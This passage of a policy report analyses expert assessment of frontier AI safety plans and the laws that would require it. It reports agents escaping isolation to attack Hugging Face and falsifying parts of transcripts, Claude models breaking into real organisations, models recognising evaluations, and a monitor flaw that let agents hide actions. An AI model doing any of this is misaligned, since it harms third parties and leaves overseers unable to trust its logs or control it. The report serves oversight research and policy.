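- Developers show that they can shut their models down, and the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, subject to review by a court.
- Developers report how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state can cap it.
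- Developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, and whistleblower protection extends to contractors and former employees.

According to the Governor's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the standards apply to all AI companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would apply to major developers of advanced models.

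Newsom's order had asked about standards that an IVO would judge to be adequate, which would have let a private body decide what counts as safe enough. The agency instead recommended that the state set the standards and IVOs work out how to test for them. This partly addresses the complaint about unwritten rules, although the state still has to write standards precise enough to test.

Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the burden of proof would also move to the developer. If a company could not show that it met the standards, a court could stop it from developing models further until it did. Birch's failure to measure its safeguards would itself count against it.

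| | Schwab | Brundage and colleagues | ARI | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard for a good plan | New York regulator | Regulators, industry and the company's own policies | Federal regulator | State |
| Who judges the plan | Accredited private assessors | Private assessors, with government oversight | Federal government only | Private IVOs licensed by the state |
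| When | Before training, after release and after incidents | From a few weeks to continuous, depending on the level | Continuously | Throughout training, development and deployment |
| Legal duty on developers | Yes | Not among its recommendations | Yes | Yes |

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly. He said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). In September he had declined to commit to two of the requirements Newsom wanted (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026).

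Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report, said the company was encouraged to see progress on independent evaluation. AVERI, the non-profit where Brundage works, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature. Newsom's office collected much of the published praise, so it is weak evidence of how other developers will react.

None of the recommendations is law, and legislators can't introduce new bills until they return on December 7. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours and supports the plan, expects companies to challenge it in court. They could argue that it violates free speech, reaches beyond California's borders, or allows shutdowns without due process. He also thinks there are too few qualified assessors to examine every developer in depth.

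Timing is another obstacle. A law that California passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, the same month as the audit requirement in Illinois. Legislators could make it take effect at once, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. If they passed it in a special session, it would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

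## Whether outside experts can tell if a plan works

Requiring companies to commission expert assessments makes sense only if the experts can judge whether a safety plan works. Trade groups doubt they can because tests of dangerous capabilities are immature, and supporters answer that developers rely on the same tests. Since 2025, outside researchers have conducted reviews inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most of them came from METR, the group that compared twelve companies' safety plans. The researchers have repeatedly found errors and overstatements that the public could not have found, but they have had much less success in showing that the remaining risk is low.

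Each existing review examined only part of what an expert assessment would cover, such as one section of a company's own risk report, one incident or one safeguard.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, Anthropic makes its own case for how much danger its models pose. METR first examined such a case in October 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that two Claude models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR said at the time that its practices would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

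Later reviews involved exchanges with the company. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the full review, Anthropic gave the reviewers five passages that it kept out of the public version and answered more than two dozen of their questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, which covers the risk that AI takes over enough of AI development to speed it up sharply. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". The reviewers found that its evidence did not adequately support the rating and that a survey answer had been miscounted. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

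A compliance auditor with the survey data might have caught the miscount. But she would have had no reason to ask whether the evidence justified the words "very low", because the company's plan doesn't promise that its arguments will be good.

The most revealing review came in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's August case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. That case, set out in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Some concern alignment, such as the claim that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. Others are that monitoring and similar safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

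The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

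The reviewers' reason for agreeing limits how long their agreement lasts. If the risk is low because a model can't do very much, it has to be assessed again for the next model, and Anthropic lists sudden jumps in capability among the limitations of its analysis. A conclusion based on proven safeguards might still hold for a new model that used the same ones.

Supporters of expert assessment can point out that no compliance audit would have shown, as this review did, that the conclusion was correct but the argument for it was weak. Sceptics can point out that the verdict was three people's best guess, which is close to what TechNet meant by a "highly subjective" determination. The review would be very useful to a regulator deciding where to look harder, but it would be a poor basis for a fine.

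### How fast Anthropic's research is going

Anthropic's voluntary policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

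The public sentence was arguably true but gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not go as far as accepting METR's view of the July models.

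METR published a second, much deeper study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers went beyond the company's written argument and worked from internal data. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

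The gap between 1.9 and 12 gives a fair idea of how much the result depends on the choice of measure. The interval also includes the factor of two, so even with this much access, the assessors could say that Anthropic was near the threshold but could not say with confidence which side it was on.

Access changed what experts believed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi on a blog about AI, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Estimates by knowledgeable outsiders relying on public information were far too low.

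The public has to take most of this on trust. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team might have interpreted the same material differently, and readers cannot check METR's interpretation against the evidence.

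Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one sceptic of rapid acceleration was unconvinced, writing that the assessment "is missing too much", and that Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

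McCandlish's worry is reasonable, since publishing a recipe for faster AI development would work against the goal of making AI safer. But it is a reason to keep the evidence from the public and competitors, and a much weaker reason to withhold it from a second team of assessors under the same confidentiality terms.

### Reviews of OpenAI

OpenAI has let outsiders examine an incident and a safeguard. In July 2026 it was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must attack software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

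Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened and concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work, and less to steal answers. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Assessors who sample a company's test logs normally assume the logs are accurate, so this finding weakens such logs as evidence.

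The investigators acknowledged that some relevant activity was missing from their data. They also said the transcripts were so long that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the scope, which left out its plans for preventing a repeat, so the investigators did not judge whether those plans would work.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice so it could answer questions and give them a fuller set of transcripts. They did not learn until the third visit that a term they had read as a project phase was the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published the mistake.

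The other review tested a safeguard by attacking it. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to probe the system that OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches.

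The reviewers got past the safeguard, OpenAI accepted the result, and engineers changed the system, so there is no need to debate whether this verdict was subjective. But the same work could not have shown that the system was sound, because a team that finds no weakness may have missed one.

The companies controlled what the reviewers could see and publish, and the terms varied a lot:

| Review | What the reviewers saw | What the developer could hold back from the public |
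|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misalignment argument (Jurkovic and colleagues) | The internal version of the risk report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Research speed at Anthropic (METR) | Four researchers for 11 weeks; scores of unreleased models; interviews with staff | Any non-public information, though METR could say that redactions had occurred |
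| Hugging Face attack (Wijk and colleagues) | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work |
| OpenAI's monitoring system (The Straits Times) | Two researchers over three weeks; code, documents and some staff | Everything except a broad summary; the reviewers could not disclose redactions on their own |

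OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, but the public received only the summary. Of the four reviews, this one had the most concrete findings about a safeguard.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) supports a more hopeful view of what reviewers can establish. It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for the risk that AI agents inside them would start operating outside the company's control. METR (2026) says that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it bound this risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It also thinks that reviewing a whole company periodically is more promising than reviewing one model at release.

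METR's review is the best evidence that outside experts with enough access can reach a conclusion about residual risk, rather than only list doubts. It covered one kind of risk during one month, and within six months agents at OpenAI had carried out the Hugging Face attack. METR's bound may have been correct for the models of March, but a law that required such a review once a year would still not have covered the summer.

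### Models that recognise tests

Assessors test how a model behaves by giving it chances to misbehave. The results are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use only if it acts the same way there as in the test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

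That figure removes the usual grounds for assuming that the model behaves no worse when it doesn't suspect a test, though it doesn't establish that the model behaves worse. Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no misconduct. If every scenario is a fair sample of normal behaviour, she can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If she counts only the 4% of scenarios in which the model gave no sign of suspicion, she has 40 clean results and can say only that the rate is below about 7%. Even this more cautious bound is too low if a model can suspect a test without showing it.

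An assessor in this position should widen the range of her risk estimate. She has no basis for raising her central estimate, and the tests alone don't justify calling the risk low.

The institute ran into this difficulty in its own work. In July, a Claude model, Mythos 5, attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could reflect better training or the models' suspicion that they were being tested, and the institute can't tell which from the replay. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate, so a belief that nothing was real does not seem to explain that model's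 attacks.

Anthropic has the same concern about its own evidence. Its August risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises advice on building safety tests that the company published in November. The company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Results can shift with choices as small as whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended, and a test of single questions can miss harm that emerges gradually over a long conversation.

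Judging whether a safety plan works may well get harder. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from developers, governments, non-profits and universities about how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that as systems take on longer tasks with less supervision, the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust them.

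A model's ability to detect signs of a test affects the assessment of misuse much less. Classifiers block the same text whether or not the model detects those signs, so skilled attackers could still discover that the hypothetical developer's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, not the 98% it claims. Estimates of how much a model can help an attacker are less reliable, because a model that detects signs of a test might not show its full ability.

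Whether experts can tell if a plan works depends on which part they are judging. They can measure safeguards against human misuse fairly well, at least against attackers no more skilled than they are. For the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, they can find flaws in the safety argument and gaps in the monitoring, but they cannot yet certify that the risk is low.

### Tests that reached real systems

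Several incidents in 2026 allow a check on both kinds of outside review. Anthropic disclosed three of its own on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the models were told they had no internet connection, but they did have one, and models got into the systems of three real organisations. TechSpot counts six runs across the three incidents and attributes the faulty set-up to a misunderstanding.

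Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The company's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The developers' plans foresaw this in general terms. The state laws list a model's evasion of its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and both companies knew that agents with hacking skills needed isolation. OpenAI meant its agents to be fully isolated, and Anthropic's August risk report, published two weeks after the first disclosure, lists sandboxing during training and evaluation among its protections. But neither company seems to have examined the possibility that the isolation was missing. Plans mostly treat testing as the way to find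 out whether a model is dangerous, and those that METR compared in 2025 focused their safeguards on released models and the theft of weights.

We can only infer whether a compliance audit would have caught the faulty connection, and the answer depends on the plan's wording. If a plan promised to run dangerous tests only in sealed environments, an auditor could demand proof. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos thinks long-established security practice covers incidents of this kind. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he describes the Hugging Face attack as more about containment than about an attacker, and he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incident. Auditors routinely check ordinary computer networks for this sort of fault. But an auditor who only read the documents would have seen instructions stating that there was no internet access, and would have marked the requirement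 as met.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says that the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it writes to satisfy California law, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor would have had nothing to check on internal deployment, and a statutory audit might well have passed the company in the same year as the break-ins.

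An expert assessor could have asked about hazards that the plan left out, but she could easily have missed this one. At the first assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, assessors test the model and would probably never look at a contractor's test environment. At the second, they read samples of test logs. An assessor who drew 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six in which a model broke in. She would have needed about 15,000 runs for a 50% chance. She would have done far better to check for herself whether the test environment could reach the internet. One person might have found in an afternoon what a large search of transcripts found months later.

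Experts probably would not have predicted the models' behaviour either. One person who investigated the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it had surprised them. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, outside experts were running the model when it misbehaved, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that they had deliberately given it internet access. Expert testing of dangerous models can itself cause incidents, so a law that required more of it would also have to require safe places to do it.

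Outside review did help in one documented case. Anthropic found the January incident because it was preparing to hand over records. The company's own staff made the discovery, but supporters of audits predict this kind of effect.

The same August risk report disclosed a problem that an auditor could check more easily. Anthropic's classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and the company retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a plan says that classifiers cover certain traffic, a yearly auditor can compare that promise with the logs. This lapse is the best argument in the 2026 record for the Illinois approach.

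After an incident, an auditor can establish that someone connected a test environment to the internet, but it takes expertise to judge why the model kept attacking when it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic first told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, and in September it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Some observers still prefer the simpler explanation. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that cases like Hugging Face offer little evidence that models act of their own volition, though it also says the technology carries real risks.

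METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to its source, including any training runs that reinforced it, and to check whether the developer's countermeasures would remove the cause. It admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. Anthropic has signed an agreement, whose terms it published, that gives METR eight weeks with an option to extend. METR also gets access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information. If METR finds a cause in the training that Anthropic had missed, that will be the clearest success so far for supporters of expert assessment.

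### What would change minds

Most of the evidence above is about problems that reviewers found, so it is hard to know how many they missed. A developer could measure this with a blind trial by preparing several versions of a safeguard, leaving known weaknesses in some of them, and asking assessors which are sound. Developers already have some of the materials, since Anthropic has deliberately designed training processes to produce misaligned models and cites the experience in its August report. If assessors found nearly all the planted faults and raised few false alarms, sceptics ought to become more confident in expert review. If they missed half, supporters would have to accept that a favourable report means very little.

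Another test is whether assessors agree with each other. Two teams could review the same model separately, with the same access, and publish their estimates before seeing each other's. TechNet's complaint about subjective verdicts would be much weaker if the teams usually reached similar estimates. Anthropic could try this on a small scale now by showing a second team its redacted evidence on research speed.

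Some evidence about reviewers' judgment will emerge without a dedicated study. METR's forecast that Anthropic's research could accelerate further can be checked against next year's models. Reviewers who called the risk low in 2026 also made a kind of prediction, but a year without a catastrophe would prove little, because catastrophes should be rare anyway. A serious failure in a system that assessors had recently passed would be much more informative and would count heavily against relying on their approval.

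The case for expert review also depends on how many of the problems a cheaper check would have found. A diligent auditor with the right to inspect could have found the miscounted survey, the classifier gap and the live internet connection. Finding the weak argument for low misalignment risk, the holes in OpenAI's monitoring and the rounding of "about two" down to "not yet" took people who understood the subject. If the most important problems keep being ones an auditor could find, the case for going beyond a strong compliance audit gets weaker.

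## Who decides how much remaining risk is acceptable

Even if an assessor could measure residual risk perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much of it is acceptable. Suppose she proves that the hypothetical developer's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, so one attack can be expected to succeed every five years. Whether the company should release the model still depends on how much risk people will accept in return for its benefits.

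### Limits in statutes and proposals

In SB 53, the California Legislature let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. A plan must cover the "adequacy of mitigations", but the Act doesn't define adequacy. It specifies how much harm counts as a catastrophe but doesn't limit how likely one may be. A company could write that it accepts one successful biological attack every two years, and it would comply as long as it kept to that figure.

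California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, relied on "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence lawsuits. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of *critical harm*, such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A separate clause would have banned the release of any model that still posed such a risk.

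The bill gave courts four things to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risk. Birch, the developer with the vague plan, would do well only on faithfulness to it. But if every developer tested as little as Birch, the comparison with other companies would make Birch look normal.

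Courts sometimes judge reasonableness by calculation. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the earlier calculation, raising Birch's safeguards to Alder's level would prevent about $340 million in expected damage a year. Skipping that improvement would be unreasonable if it cost $5 million but might be acceptable if it cost $500 million. On this reading, reasonable care has no fixed limit on risk and allows more risk where safeguards are expensive.

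SB 1047's yearly compliance audit would also have been partly an expert assessment. It covered the whole section, including the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk, so the auditor would have needed a view on the remaining risk. Separately, a senior executive would have had to sign a yearly assessment of the risk that the company's plan was insufficient even if staff followed it.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, while smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His objection concerns which models the bill covered, and it would apply to almost any standard based on size.

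New York's original RAISE Act banned the deployment of any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) classed the ban as strict liability, meaning a developer could break it without being careless. The developer that honestly believed its safeguards stopped 98% of attackers could therefore have broken the law if a court thought one attack every five years was unreasonable. The 2026 amendment deleted the ban, as Cooley notes, so no court has had to decide what "unreasonable" means for a frontier model.

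The EU lets developers set their own limits on acceptable risk but regulates how they do so. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) must define measurable tiers of capability for the main risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must justify why using these tiers keeps risk acceptable and add a safety margin for likely problems, such as tests missing some of a model's abilities or attackers getting around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead. But the Code allows risk estimates as loose as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.

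METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies subject to the Code and SB 53, gives an example of a measurable tier. A model reaches the sample cyber tier when it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Staff can test this ability, but the developer must still judge how many attacks would follow and whether its safeguards would stop enough of them. METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient.

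ARI's federal blueprint would have a regulator set minimum standards using its own judgement rather than an average of industry custom. This avoids the weakness in SB 1047's comparison between companies. ARI bases its standards on capabilities and conduct, so it doesn't propose a tolerable probability of catastrophe either.

| Standard | Who sets the limit | What the limit is | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
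| SB 53 | Developer | Whatever its plan treats as adequate | In force |
| SB 1047 | Courts | Reasonable care, and no release with "unreasonable risk" | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Original RAISE Act | Courts | No deployment that creates "unreasonable risk" | Ban deleted in 2026 |
| EU Code | Developer, supervised by the Commission | Capability tiers with a safety margin | In force for signatories |
| ARI blueprint | Federal regulator | Minimum standards, updated on a fixed cycle | Proposal |

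### Numerical targets in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in some older industries do use numbers to define acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. One goal is that an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Commission staff translate the goals into engineering targets, including less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Across the roughly 94 reactors in the United States, that would mean at most about one damaged core a century. The Commission uses the goals to guide its decisions, but they aren't conditions in each plant's licence.

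The Federal Aviation Administration requires any system failure that would prevent an airliner from landing safely to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived the figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with a tenth of such accidents due to aircraft systems. They therefore set a limit of one in ten million for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is one in a billion.

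These targets still depend on judgement. Boeing's engineers rated a malfunction of the 737 MAX's new flight control software as less than catastrophic, partly because they assumed pilots would react quickly. The one-in-a-billion target therefore didn't apply to the software, which contributed to two crashes.

Nuclear and aviation engineers can count how often valves and sensors fail, then calculate how often several would fail together. They can also check the result against history. Five power reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. Frontier AI has no comparable record. Developers replace their models within months, and no model has yet caused a catastrophe of the size the state laws define. If developers had operated frontier models for a combined 50 model-years without one, that would statistically rule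 out only rates above about 6% per model per year, which is far too weak a limit to support a target like the nuclear one.

Misuse is even harder to quantify because attackers, unlike mechanical parts, adapt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. Instead, it specifies the kind of attack that a plant must be able to withstand. Legislators could do the same for AI by requiring safeguards to withstand, for example, a team of skilled attackers working for a month. An assessor could test that without estimating how many such teams exist.

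In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They offer the figure only as an illustration, but it shows how demanding an aviation-style target would be. The hypothetical developer in the sketch claims a rate of 0.04 successful attacks a year. Even if only one in a hundred of those attacks killed 1,000 people, the risk would be 4,000 times the limit.

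### Attempts to estimate AI risk

For its 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records, about the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median specialist estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

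The specialists mostly expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the researchers' tests suggested that a model released in April 2025 already had. The specialists' estimates of the effect of safeguards may be more accurate than their forecasts of timing, but nobody can check this.

Estimates of the risk also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament that the same institute ran, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent forecasting record, gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Participants debated for months, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasoning, but the two groups' estimates hardly moved closer. The forecasts cover the whole century and every developer, so they are weak evidence about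 one company's model. But a regulator who relied on the experts would be working from a risk estimate six to eight times higher than one who relied on the superforecasters.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack by dividing each into steps and estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Some estimates came from human experts, who revised their answers after seeing one another's reasoning, and others from language models simulating experts. They linked the estimates to benchmark scores and ran thousands of simulations to combine the uncertainties. They found that AI increased the risk, through different mechanisms in different kinds of attack.

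Like the invented example, this method multiplies its estimates, so errors multiply too. If each of three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so a factor of about seven is more typical. The result is too imprecise to tell whether a model meets a strict numerical limit, but it can be good enough to compare two sets of safeguards, since the same guess about the number of attackers applies to both.

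### What could follow from a bad verdict

An assessor's finding that Birch's safeguards stop only 80% of determined attackers could have consequences of very different force:

1. *Publication.* The public learns of the finding, and Birch may release the model anyway.
2. *A duty to respond.* Birch must state by a deadline what it will change, or why it disagrees.
3. *A required fix.* A regulator orders Birch to improve the safeguards while the model stays on the market.
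4. *Delayed release.* Birch has to wait until the improvement is in place or the dispute is over.
5. *Prohibition.* Birch may not release the model, or must withdraw it.

Many supporters of outside review ask only that its findings be published. Anthropic has proposed that an independent evaluator publish its judgement, and Illinois requires a developer to publish its audit but not to follow the recommendations. Much of the opposition concerns stronger requirements. Dean Ball objected to preapproval, NetChoice attacked a proposed ban on unreasonable risk, and Hochul's rewrite removed New York's ban but kept the duty to publish.

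Trade groups fought the Illinois audit, which doesn't block any release. Some supporters want more than publication. ARI would halt deployment during a dispute over a safeguard, and California's agency recommends emergency shutdown orders. Opponents who suspect that publication leads to prohibition can point out that California moved from SB 53 to that recommendation in 14 months.

How severe the consequence of failing an assessment is should depend partly on how often assessors are wrong. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, 4 of them unsafe, and an assessor catches 3 of the unsafe models but wrongly fails 1 in 10 of the 16 safe ones. She fails 4.6 models a year on average, and about a third of those verdicts are mistakes. If the only consequence is that the verdict is published, the company can respond to a mistake with its own evidence, but a mistaken prohibition keeps a safe model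 from people until it is corrected.

A duty to respond is a sensible middle step that few people in this debate discuss. American aviation already has one. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot order changes. When it sends the Department of Transportation a recommendation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. Under a similar rule, Birch could still release its model, but its managers would have to explain publicly why 80% was good enough.

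### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has already taken the strongest step without publishing a standard. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary programme for companies to share new models with the government before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

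The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, and Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

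An anonymous White House official told Politico that officials acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us". Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the US government was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

Much of this dispute was about how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic acknowledged when it released the model that its safeguards were imperfect. The two sides disagreed about whether a narrow weakness justified withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Without a published limit on acceptable risk, neither side could show that the other was wrong.

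In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to its models and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. That scale could become part of the missing standard, but the companies would be writing it. Because the government negotiated the terms in private, the next developer can't tell what would get its model withdrawn.

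OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. The programme's rules were still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

A government can publish its limit on acceptable risk while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have for decades set public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

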